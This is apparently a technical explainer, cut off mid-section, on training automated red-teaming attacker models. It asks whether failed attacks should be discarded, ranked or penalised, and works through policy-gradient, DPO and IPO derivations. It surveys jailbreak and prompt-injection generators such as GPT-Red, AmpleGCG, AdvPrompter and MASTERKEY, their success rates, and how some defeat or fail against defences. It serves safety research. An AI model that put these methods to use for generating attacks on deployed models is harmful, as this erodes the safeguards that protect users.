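# Training automated red-teaming models on failed attacks as well as successful ones

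## How attack generators are trained, and what counts as a failed attempt

Automated red-teaming uses one language model, the attacker, to find inputs that make another, the target, behave unsafely. A judge, which is either a classifier or a third language model, scores each of the target's responses for harm. Developers use the results to measure how robust the target is and to train it to resist attacks. Most of an untrained attacker's attempts fail. Some developers discard these failures, while others train the attacker on them.

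### Why developers automate

For years, people mostly wrote attacks by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red-teaming. But human labour is expensive, which limits the number and variety of attacks.

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can also overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the user never gave. GPT-Red succeeded more often than human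 red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### Once round the loop

The basic procedure comes from Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. With later refinements, one round goes like this:

1. The developer picks a goal, meaning the unsafe behaviour to elicit.
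2. The attacker writes a prompt for that goal, or holds a conversation of several turns.
3. The target responds.
4. The judge scores the response.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights in light of the score.

The prompt or conversation, the response and the score together make up one attempt. When the training algorithm is reinforcement learning, the attacker's objective, in the form that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give it, is to maximise

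E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(attacker ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y is the target's response, and r is the judge's probability that the response is harmful. The KL term measures how far the attacker's distribution over text has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Without some such price the attacker can slide into unreadable text that happens to score well.

Perez and colleagues used the same goal for every prompt, which in their main experiment was to elicit an offensive reply. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model produce thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no criterion for the judge. They then trained the attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026)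 takes the same approach, with a scoring rubric for each goal.

### The first supervised and reinforcement-trained attackers

The disagreement over failures was already present in the 2022 experiment. The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The attacker was also Gopher, and the judge was a smaller Gopher model that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise offensive language. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

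For the supervised variant, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker to imitate those successful questions. They held back a tenth for validation and trained on the rest only once, to keep the generated questions varied. They did not use the other 480,000 or so unsuccessful questions. The new attacker drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

The reinforcement variant started from the supervised attacker and continued writing new questions, with a higher reward the more confident the judge was that the reply was offensive. A harmless reply earned a reward of about zero, and the only reward below zero was a flat −3 for text without a question mark. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic, also learns to predict the reward for each question, and it updates the attacker using the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the prediction. Once the attacker does well enough for the prediction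 to be above zero, a question that draws a harmless reply has a negative advantage, and the update makes that question less likely.

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning under several KL penalties. It drew offensive replies 42.3% of the time with the lightest penalty they tried and 13.9% with the heaviest. Its questions were much less varied under the lightest penalty, and 78% of them contained the same word. These results are for a 2022 chatbot and don't measure how current models respond.

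The experiment can't show how much of the jump from 8.7% to 42.3% came from learning from failures. The second attacker had the first one's training plus its own, saw fresh questions throughout, and had a different objective. Any of these differences could account for much of the gain. Perez and colleagues also use "failing test case" to mean a question on which the target failed, so their failing test cases are successful attacks.

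### What a failure consists of

A failed attempt is one whose response the judge scores below the threshold for success. Yun and colleagues, for instance, put the threshold at a probability of 0.5. That definition refers only to a number, and quite different events can produce the same low number:

- The target refused, or answered so vaguely that the response did no harm.
- The prompt drifted from its goal and asked for something else. Beutel and colleagues found an extreme case in an attacker that they had trained on a general moderation score alone. It succeeded 96% of the time by that score and 0% of the time by the criteria for the specific goals.
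- The text was incoherent, or broke the rules of the exercise, for example by altering content that a real adversary could not reach.
- The attacker itself declined to write a prompt, as GPT-4 did for about 85% of requests in preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026).
- The judge erred. On one family of attacks Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured success at 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

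Different kinds of failed attempt should be treated differently because they are evidence about different things. A refusal is evidence only about the model that refused. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early GPT-Red run had found against one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, and the attacks did not always work. A prompt that one model refuses may therefore work on another, or may need only one revision to work on the first. Training the generator to produce that prompt less often could also make it produce similar, more promising prompts less often.

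Some attempts fail because the attacker drifts from its goal, writes incoherently or refuses. These attempts would fail against any target, a developer can often detect them without querying the target, and training against them carries little risk. When the judge mislabels an attempt, training on that label is worse than discarding the attempt, because the update pushes the attacker in the wrong direction.

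A single score for each attempt hides these distinctions. GPT-Red's prompt-injection training gives invalid attacks a reward of 0 and rewards valid ones only if they succeed, so a valid attack that the target resisted also goes unrewarded. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) scores the parts separately. One score measures how far the target's response meets the goal, and another measures whether the prompt is faithful to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and is coherent. For attackers that reason before writing, a third score covers the reasoning and drops to zero if the attacker censors itself. The method normalises each score before combining them, so that a score with little spread still affects the total. A faithful, coherent prompt can then receive some credit even if the target refuses. *CHASE* (2026) specifically addresses drift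 by multiplying the components of its reward, so that straying from the goal lowers the whole reward.

Language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. A prompt that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of being recorded as a failure if it is tried only once. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times and measuring its quality by its average success.

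### Discard, rank or penalise

Success-only training discards failed attempts and trains the attacker to imitate the successful ones, as in the supervised variant of 2022. *CHASE* cites a later system, MART, that alternates red-teaming with rejection sampling, which likewise samples many candidates and keeps the best.

Preference training ranks failed attempts. It takes pairs of attempts and adjusts the attacker to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. AdvGame, a system that Bullwinkel and colleagues compare with their own, trains its attacker this way.

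Reward training can penalise failed attempts. Each attempt is weighted in the update by its advantage, and an attempt that scores below the baseline becomes less likely. The baseline may be a learned prediction, as it was for Perez and colleagues, or the average reward for a group of attempts at the same goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues and *CHASE* both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the group average. In its standard form, GRPO computes the advantage as (r − μ) / σ, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

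To illustrate how much of the failure data each method uses, suppose an attacker makes five attempts at each of four goals, and the judge scores each attempt 1 or 0.

| Goal | Successes | Attempts imitated (discard) | Pairs available (rank) | Advantage of a success / a failure (penalise, GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 2 | 6 | +1.22 / −0.82 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 | +2.00 / −0.50 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | none / 0 |
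| D | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | none / 0 |

Success-only training uses none of the 17 failures, and the other two methods use seven. The ten failures on goals C and D change nothing under any of the three methods, because no attempt within either group did better than another. So "learning from failures" often means learning from failures on goals that the attacker can already sometimes achieve. Those ten failures could still contribute under a different setup. With one baseline for the whole batch (an average reward of 0.15), each would have a raw advantage of −0.15. With graded scores, a vague answer could outrank a flat refusal, so goals C and D could also yield pairs and advantages.

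### Counting success

Three of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 15%. ASR@k is instead the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With five attempts per goal, the attacker succeeded on two of the four goals, so ASR@5 is 50%. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) uses ASR without a suffix to mean ASR@1, which allows one attempt per goal and has an expected value of 15% in this example.

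Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 independent attempts, even if the attacker doesn't improve. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published claims that one attack method beats another rest on rates that measure different quantities. A claim that training on failures raised the ASR means little unless the number of attempts (k), the target and the judge stayed the same.

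The twenty attempts in the example are on-policy when the attacker has just written them, because they come from the attacker as it currently is. Once an update changes the attacker, the same attempts are off-policy, as attempts borrowed from another model would be. Some algorithms need on-policy data. Yun and colleagues say that proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method, does not naturally allow the reuse of old attempts, and they instead choose an off-policy objective with a store of past attempts. The store keeps every attempt with its score, including failures. To make the target safer, they use a separate collection that contains only prompts that reach a threshold score, so the failures help train only the attacker.

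### Showing failures to an attacker without training it

An attacker can also use its failures without updating its weights. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), one model compares earlier prompts by how close each came to working and writes out what separates the better from the worse, and that analysis shapes the attacker's next instructions. Perez and colleagues (2022) more simply put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, strongly favouring the successful ones, and raised the rate of offensive replies from 3.7% to 7.7%.

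Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries to the target and found that it succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier queries than when it made the same number of independent tries. The benefit lasts only as long as those results stay in the attacker's context. On ten held-out data-theft tasks, where each attacker could carry lessons from one attempt to the next, a frozen GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. GPT-Red had the benefit of both training and feedback in context, since it was trained in a setting where it could query the target and revise its attacks. Here, training on failures means that a failure changes the attacker's weights, so using earlier results in context does not count.

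### The question

Is an attacker trained on both the failures and the successes in a pool of attempts better than one trained only on the successes from the same pool? "Better" can mean a higher attack success rate (ASR) or more unique attacks, counted as clusters of successful attempts that differ in meaning. These two measures can diverge, as they did in 2022.

It is hard to train both attackers on the same pool of attempts when one uses on-policy reward training and the other learns only from successes. On-policy training generates new attempts as it goes, and after the first update these differ from the ones a success-only attacker would have produced. A fair test has to either train both attackers on the same fixed pool or give the success-only attacker as many rounds of fresh attempts as the other gets.

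## The case for training on successes alone

Success-only training minimizes the average of −log π(x) over the successful attempts, where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x for a given goal. Language model pre-training uses the same loss, so developers know how it behaves. They also don't need a learned baseline or a scale for the rewards.

Imitation is also stable. The loss can't fall below zero, and every update moves the attacker towards text that exists and has worked. When training lowers the probability of a failed prompt, log π(x) can fall indefinitely, and the update doesn't determine what the attacker should write instead. The freed probability may go to another failing prompt or to nonsense. This is one reason reward training usually includes a KL penalty, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, compares the attacker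 with a frozen reference model. Imitation needs no reference model, but this doesn't always save much memory. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use DPO to train a small adapter on top of a frozen model, which also serves as the reference.

A success is also more informative than a failure when successes are scarce. Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker succeeded 3.7% of the time, so learning that a question worked narrows it down to a small part of what the attacker can write, while learning that it failed barely narrows it down.

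Because probabilities sum to one, raising the total probability of the successful prompts lowers the total probability of all the others. An attacker that imitated its own successes perfectly would have the original attacker's distribution conditioned on success. Working prompts would keep their probabilities relative to one another, and failing prompts would drop to zero, even though the loss included no failures. Of all the attackers that always succeed, this one is the closest to the original in KL divergence. Real training stops far short of that limit. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained by imitation succeeded only 8.7% of the time.

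### Why negative weights cancel on average

There is a stronger argument, which applies when the attempts are on-policy. Let r(x) be 1 if prompt x succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attacker's success probability on the goal is p = Σ π(x) r(x), summed over all prompts. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the direction in which to change the weights so as to raise p is

∇p = Σ ∇π(x) r(x) = Σ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x) = E[r ∇log π]

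Failures have r = 0 and contribute nothing. Now subtract a constant baseline b from every reward, so that failures get a weight of −b:

E[(r − b) ∇log π] = E[r ∇log π] − b · E[∇log π]

The last term is zero, because

E[∇log π] = Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

The expected update is therefore the same for any b. The baseline pushes down every attempt, including successes, in proportion to how often the attacker writes it, which has no effect on average. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, a baseline for the whole batch gave each of the ten failures on goals C and D a weight of −0.15. Over many such batches, those negative weights would have no net effect on the direction of training.

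The baseline b does change the variance, meaning how much the update differs from one batch to the next. Suppose that ∇log π has about the same length for every prompt. The mean squared length of the update from a single attempt is then proportional to p with no baseline and to p(1 − p) with b = p, which is the best constant in this case. The baseline therefore removes a fraction p of the noise, which is 50% for an attacker that succeeds half the time but only 3.7% for one that succeeds 3.7% of the time. Under this assumption, giving failures a negative weight helps least when nearly every attempt fails.

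Variance matters in practice because noisier updates require more attempts or smaller steps, and every attempt uses a query to the target. But reducing variance only improves efficiency, and a developer could get the same reduction with a larger batch.

### What averaging over successes favours

Success-only training isn't quite the same as maximising p, because it averages over the successes and not over all attempts. With on-policy samples, its expected gradient for one goal is

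E[∇log π | success] = E[r ∇log π] / p = ∇p / p = ∇log p

Dividing by p, the probability of success on a goal, gives hard goals more weight. Across many goals, reward training with a constant baseline increases the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of goals achieved with one attempt at each. Averaging over successes within each goal increases the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and so the chance of achieving every goal with one attempt at each. A developer who wants coverage may well prefer the second objective.

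The extra weight is limited because the attacker makes only k attempts at each goal. With probability (1 − p)^k, none succeeds and the goal drops out of that round. The expected update is therefore (1 − (1 − p)^k) ∇log p, so the weight on ∇p never exceeds k.

| Success probability p | Weight on ∇p, constant-baseline reward training | Weight on ∇p, success-only, unlimited attempts | Weight on ∇p, success-only, 5 attempts |
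|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |

This also depends on averaging within each goal. If the developer pools the successes from all goals and weights them equally, a goal with p = 0.5 supplies fifty times as many examples as one with p = 0.01. The pooled update then points in the same direction as the update from reward training, and the extra weight on hard goals disappears.

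### Where the equality fails

The cancellation requires on-policy attempts. If the attempts come from another distribution μ, such as an older version of the attacker or a different model, the average of ∇log π under μ is generally not zero. This average is the direction that moves the attacker toward imitating the whole pool of attempts. Subtracting b therefore pushes the attacker away from the pool as a whole, and the expected update depends on b.

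Borrowed attempts, stored attempts and a second pass over the same batch all break the equality in this way. Weighting each attempt by π(x)/μ(x) restores it in principle, provided μ could have produced every prompt the attacker might write. But the ratio for a long prompt is a product over its tokens, and a 5% difference at each of 100 tokens compounds to a factor of about 130. The argument also doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales the update for each goal.

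The argument for discarding failures has another gap when training reuses a fixed pool of attempts. A neural network's weights affect many prompts at once, so raising the probability of a successful prompt can also raise that of similar prompts that fail. If the attacker keeps writing fresh attempts, later rounds will show this effect, but in a fixed pool the only evidence of it is in the recorded failures. The mathematics therefore supports discarding failures when attempts are fresh, but leaves the question open for a fixed pool. Only direct comparisons of imitation with preference or reward training can settle it.

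### Imitating the results of a search

The best-known attackers trained largely by imitation date from 2023 and 2024. Their success rates against the models of that time are now outdated, but they still show what imitation can achieve when there are many successful attacks to train on.

AmpleGCG learns from successful attacks found by a search algorithm, not from its own attempts. The algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and edits it step by step to make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG samples 256 candidates at each step and returns only the suffix with the lowest loss, which is gibberish. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that low-loss suffixes sometimes failed while many with a higher loss worked, so they kept and tested every candidate. On 30 harmful requests, this raised the share that succeeded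 against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77%, with about 12,000 working suffixes for each successful request.

They then ran this "overgenerate-then-filter" procedure on 445 goals, used two judges to remove the failures, and fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on the successes, which covered 318 of the goals. With 200 suffixes per goal, the new attacker succeeded on 99 of 100 held-out goals, taking about 4 seconds for each. The search had taken 122 hours over the same 100 goals. On average, only 11 of the 200 suffixes per goal worked, so a single attempt had about a 5% chance of success.

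None of the attacker's suffixes matched one that the search had tried, so it was not simply copying its training data. Its suffixes also differed more in spelling, with an average edit distance of 70 between two suffixes, compared with 28 for those from the search. Edit distance doesn't measure how many distinct attacks there were, however, because the suffixes are gibberish and can't be compared by meaning. Liao and Sun also used a sampling method that penalises similarity, so it is hard to attribute the variety to training.

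In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on more successes and on better-checked ones. Their three main settings used the same 318 goals.

| Successes used for training | Pairs of goal and suffix | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of up to 200 per goal | 58,111 | 93% |
| All of them | 6,636,586 | 96% |
| All that passed a stricter judge | 5,050,116 | 99% |

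A hundredfold increase in data raised the pre-trained attacker's ASR@100 by three percentage points, or one or two of the 50 validation goals. The same increase lowered ASR@100 from 78% to 74% for a model with no pre-training. Using all the successes also removed the balance between goals that sampling had provided, so goals with many working suffixes dominated the training data. This did no visible harm to the pre-trained attacker.

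Removing about 1.6 million pairs helped as much as adding 6.6 million had. The original judge had counted as successes many responses in which the target neither refused nor said anything harmful. An attacker trained by imitation learns to reproduce these false positives. The opposite error does it much less harm, because mislabelling a success as a failure removes only one training example.

On the 100 test goals, counting an attack as successful only if two judges agreed that it was, the full recipe raised ASR@100 from AmpleGCG's 81% to 90%. It also raised the average number of unique successful suffixes per goal from 4.8 to 7.1. The recipe differed from AmpleGCG's in both the amount of data and the filter, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

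### Learning from the attacker's own attempts

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) alternates between search and imitation. For each goal, the search builds a readable suffix one token at a time, sampling candidates from the attacker's predictions and favouring those that make the target more likely to comply. The attacker then trains on a selection of these suffixes. This improves its predictions, so the next search starts from better candidates.

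The selected suffixes come from a buffer of 256, which favours those that broke the target or had a low loss. A failed suffix with a low loss can therefore enter the training data as an example to imitate, so the method isn't strictly success-only, but it never trains the attacker to avoid a failure.

On held-out goals, the attacker reached an ASR@10 of 87.5% against Vicuna-7B and 96.1% against Mistral-7B. The judge only checked for words typical of refusals. With a stricter judge, those figures fell to 72.8% and 85.5%.

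Paulus and colleagues also trained an attacker with proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning method that Yun and colleagues rejected because it needs fresh data. Paulus's team judged the attacker's performance unsatisfactory and left it out of their main results. This is some evidence that imitation is easier to get working. But the imitating attacker learned from suffixes that a search had already improved, while proximal policy optimisation learns from what the attacker itself writes, so the search may account for the difference.

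The name of a training method can be misleading about whether it uses failed attacks, as an earlier system, *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), shows. Deng and colleagues started from 85 human-written prompts, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and fine-tuned Vicuna-13B to do the same kind of rephrasing. The last stage, reward-ranked fine-tuning, scored each new prompt by the number of targets and questions on which it worked. This stage used both successful and unsuccessful prompts, marked as positive and negative examples, so that the model could learn what distinguished them, even though its name suggests imitating only the best-ranked prompts.

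The finished attacker succeeded on 21.6% of queries, compared with 7.3% for existing prompts. In the ablation, the complete system did best, followed by the version without reward-ranked fine-tuning and then the version without the earlier fine-tuning. Removing the reward-ranked stage removed both the positive and negative examples, so the ablation supports using feedback from the targets but can't show whether the successes alone would have been enough.

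### Against newer defences

These attackers have done poorly against newer targets. Kumar and colleagues tried theirs on Llama-2-7B-Chat with circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when they resemble those behind harmful output. With 200 suffixes per goal, it succeeded on none of the 100 test goals. It succeeded on ten of the benchmark's full 520 goals, which include the training goals. An AdvPrompter attacker they trained against Vicuna-13B succeeded on 4% of goals against GPT-4o.

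Limbach and colleagues re-evaluated the original AmpleGCG in 2026 with 512 attempts per goal and a strict threshold for harm. It achieved none of the goals against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, against two adversarially trained versions of Llama-3-8B, or against any target behind a separate detector. Against models without added defences, it achieved at most 25% of the goals, and at most 2% against plain Llama-3-8B.

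These results don't show that imitation was the cause, because AmpleGCG had learned from successes against other, older targets. When Limbach and colleagues ran GCG afresh on plain Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 53% to 60% of goals, so working suffixes still existed, but AmpleGCG didn't write them. A developer could presumably collect those suffixes and train a new imitator. This would be harder for the defended versions, where GCG succeeded on at most 10% of goals, and on none with circuit breakers, leaving an imitator few or no successes to learn from.

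Limbach and colleagues say that attackers such as AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter get no signal from the deployed target that would let them adapt. For AdvPrompter, this is true only when the attacker was trained against a different model and then used on the target. AdvPrompter's training loop queries the target, but it needs the probabilities of the target's output tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

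### When successes are rare or alike

The main weakness of success-only training is that the attacker can copy only what is in the pool of successful attacks. If a round of attempts yields 20 successes, and one kind of attack makes up 5% of everything that works, there is a 36% chance that the pool contains no example of it. After training on that pool, the attacker is likely to write that kind of attack less often, so it is even more likely to be missing from the next round. Repeated rounds can narrow the attacker to a few kinds of attack, even though perfect imitation with unlimited samples would preserve every kind.

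Successful attacks appear to have been both scarce and repetitive in the 2023 and 2024 systems. Deng and colleagues found that a handful of prompts produced much of their attacker's success, with the most effective ones accounting for 38% of successes on GPT-3.5 and 42% on GPT-4. AmpleGCG-Plus got past circuit breakers with 65 suffixes, 22 of which were already in its training data. AdvPrompter had an ASR@10 of only 7.7% against Llama-2-7B, the hardest of its targets.

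Liao and Sun dropped 127 of their 445 goals from the training data because the search had found no successes for them. ∇log p should have favoured these goals most. When Liao and Sun tested the attacker on 56 of the 127, it succeeded on 96% of them with 100 suffixes each, having trained only on other goals. This supports imitation, but the goals were easier than they looked. When GCG optimised suffixes for 25 other goals at once, the suffixes it saved succeeded on 80% of the same 56, so searching for each goal separately had missed attacks that GCG could find.

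Training the attacker first on successes against an easier target can help. Paulus and colleagues had their attacker imitate suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, then trained it against Llama-2-7B as before. The attacker's ASR@10 on held-out goals rose from 7.7% to 46.1%. Another remedy is to diversify the pool of successes before imitating it, for instance by training a GFlowNet, which learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, and then imitating its best prompts. Penalising failures can at most free some probability for the missing kinds of attack, because a failed attack doesn't show what would have worked.

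Successful attacks also become scarcer as the target improves. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to refuse 2,000 of their attacker's prompts, and the attacker's ASR@6 on validation goals fell from 93.3% to 1.9%. After further training against the hardened model, the attacker was still only about a third as effective as it had been against the original. If a developer repeats this cycle, each round of hardening leaves an attacker trained only on successes with fewer examples to learn from.

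## The case for ranking failures below successes

An attacker that imitates a successful prompt copies everything about it, including its length, topic and phrasing, even if only one of these made the target comply. Comparing it with a failed prompt for the same goal helps identify which one mattered. Features that both prompts share can't explain their different outcomes, so an attacker trained on the comparison should learn mainly from the features that differ.

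Preference training on a better prompt x⁺ and a worse prompt x⁻ moves the attacker's weights in the direction ∇log π(x⁺) − ∇log π(x⁻), where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x. In a simple attacker, log π(x) is a weighted sum of the prompt's features, minus a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. The direction is then the features of x⁺ minus the features of x⁻, so anything the two prompts have in common cancels. With imitation, the direction is instead the features of x⁺ minus the average features of everything the attacker writes.

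When attempts are fresh and most fail, the average over all attempts consists mostly of failures, so ranking and imitation begin in much the same way. Let p be the fraction of attempts that succeed, S the average of ∇log π over successes, and F its average over failures. The average over all attempts is zero, so pS + (1 − p)F = 0, which gives S − F = S / (1 − p). If a developer pairs fresh successes and failures at random, the first update from ranking therefore has the same expected direction as the update from imitation.

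Any advantage of ranking must come from later updates on the same pairs or from choosing the pairs deliberately. Imitating successful prompts can accidentally make similar failing prompts more likely. With a fixed pool, ranking can make those failures less likely again, provided they are in the pool. Ranking also saves queries, and Limbach and colleagues preferred it to on-policy reinforcement learning partly because they could train on each pair many times without querying the target again.

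### The DPO loss, term by term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as reward training, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any reward r, the attacker that maximises this objective is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z, so an attacker's probabilities imply a reward for every prompt, up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which x⁺ beats x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting the implied rewards gives the loss for one pair:

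L = −log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)) ] )

Z cancels only because both prompts pursue the same goal. Each goal has its own Z, so this derivation doesn't support comparing a success on one goal with a failure on another.

- The first log-ratio measures how much likelier the attacker is to write the better prompt than the reference model is. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the attacker from before training, so the ratio starts at zero.
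- The second log-ratio measures the same thing for the worse prompt.
- β converts the gap between the two log-ratios into a difference in reward. With a smaller β, the attacker must move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.
- −log σ turns that difference into a loss, which is 0.693 when the gap is zero and approaches zero as the gap grows.

Limbach and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their main attackers. With that value, two quite different outcomes can have the same loss:

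| Outcome | Log-ratio of the successful prompt | Log-ratio of the failed prompt | β × gap | Loss | Successful prompt is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | as likely as before |
| The prompts move apart | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as likely |
| Both prompts fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.37 times as likely |

The loss depends only on the gap between the successful and failed prompts. Training can therefore lower the loss even while the attacker becomes less likely to write the successful prompt, provided that the probability of the failed prompt falls even faster.

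The loss gradient scales the direction given earlier by β · σ(−β × gap). This weight falls from 0.5β before training to about 0.38β at a gap of 5, so pairs that the attacker already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### When successful prompts become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred outputs become less likely on average even as the loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to outputs as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

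Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even when the training data is a single pair of one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

The simple attacker from the start of this section shows why x⁺ can become less likely. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be the feature vectors of the two prompts. A small step in the direction f⁺ − f⁻ raises the unnormalised score of x⁺ in proportion to |f⁺|² − f⁺·f⁻, which is small if the prompts are alike. The score of another prompt z rises in proportion to f_z·(f⁺ − f⁻), which may be larger. If the average gain across everything the attacker might write exceeds the gain for x⁺, then x⁺ becomes less likely.

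Razin and colleagues derived a similar result for language models and turned it into a measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is f⁺·f⁻ − |f⁺|², where f⁺ and f⁻ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and dispreferred outputs, summed over each output's tokens. On subsets of a public preference dataset, higher CHES scores went with larger falls in the probability of the preferred outputs. Edit distance barely predicted these falls, so two texts can differ by only a few words without causing displacement if the model represents them differently.

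They trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests by sampling two responses to each request and ranking refusals above compliance. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate also fell when they trained the model only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained it only on pairs of two compliant responses.

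Three remedies worked:

- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length
- adding an imitation loss on the preferred response
- using pairs from a more varied set of models, with human labels

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the imitation loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again above that share.

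Razin and colleagues didn't train attackers, but their finding is a problem for the argument that failures show which features mattered. A success and a failure that differ in only one feature best isolate that feature, but they are also more likely to cause displacement if the model represents the two prompts similarly. Choosing very different prompts avoids this but leaves many possible explanations for why one of them worked. A developer can at least detect displacement by tracking log π(x⁺) during training, but not by tracking the loss alone.

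### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with

L = (gap − 1/(2β))²

where the gap is again the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1 the desired gap is 5. Both trained outcomes in the table above have exactly that gap, so their IPO loss is zero and training on the pair stops. DPO would continue to widen the gap.

When a judge always ranks successes above failures, the Bradley-Terry model can fit those rankings only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO has no finite gap at which to stop. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO can then stray too far from the reference model and settle on a single output. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which presents the AdvGame system, contrasts DPO's unbounded implicit reward with the bounded preferences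 in IPO. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

The optimal policy under the IPO objective multiplies each prompt's reference probability by exp(w/β) and normalises the results, where w is the prompt's chance of beating another prompt drawn from the pool. If scores are 0 or 1 and ties count as half a win, w is always 0.5 higher for a success than for a failure. With β = 0.1, the probability of every success rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to every failure. An attacker that started with a 3.7% success rate would reach about 85%, though real training may fall well short. With graded scores, w also depends on which prompts are in the pool. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the IPO solution as an explicit function of the preferences,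 the reference model and the sampling strategy.

IPO doesn't prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two outputs without keeping the probability of either close to the reference. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. A zero loss also doesn't guarantee that the attacker is more likely to write the successful prompt than the failed one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO targets a constant improvement over the reference. If the reference was 1,000 times more likely to write the failure, an attacker that has improved that ratio by a factor of 148 is still almost seven times more likely to write it.

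Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model and uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token of a prompt:

L = −log σ(βℓ⁺ − βℓ⁻ − γ)

Averaging reduces the effect of length, and γ sets the margin by which the better prompt should outscore the worse one. But without a reference model, the loss has no explicit term to keep the attacker close to its starting point.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a ranking term to ordinary imitation:

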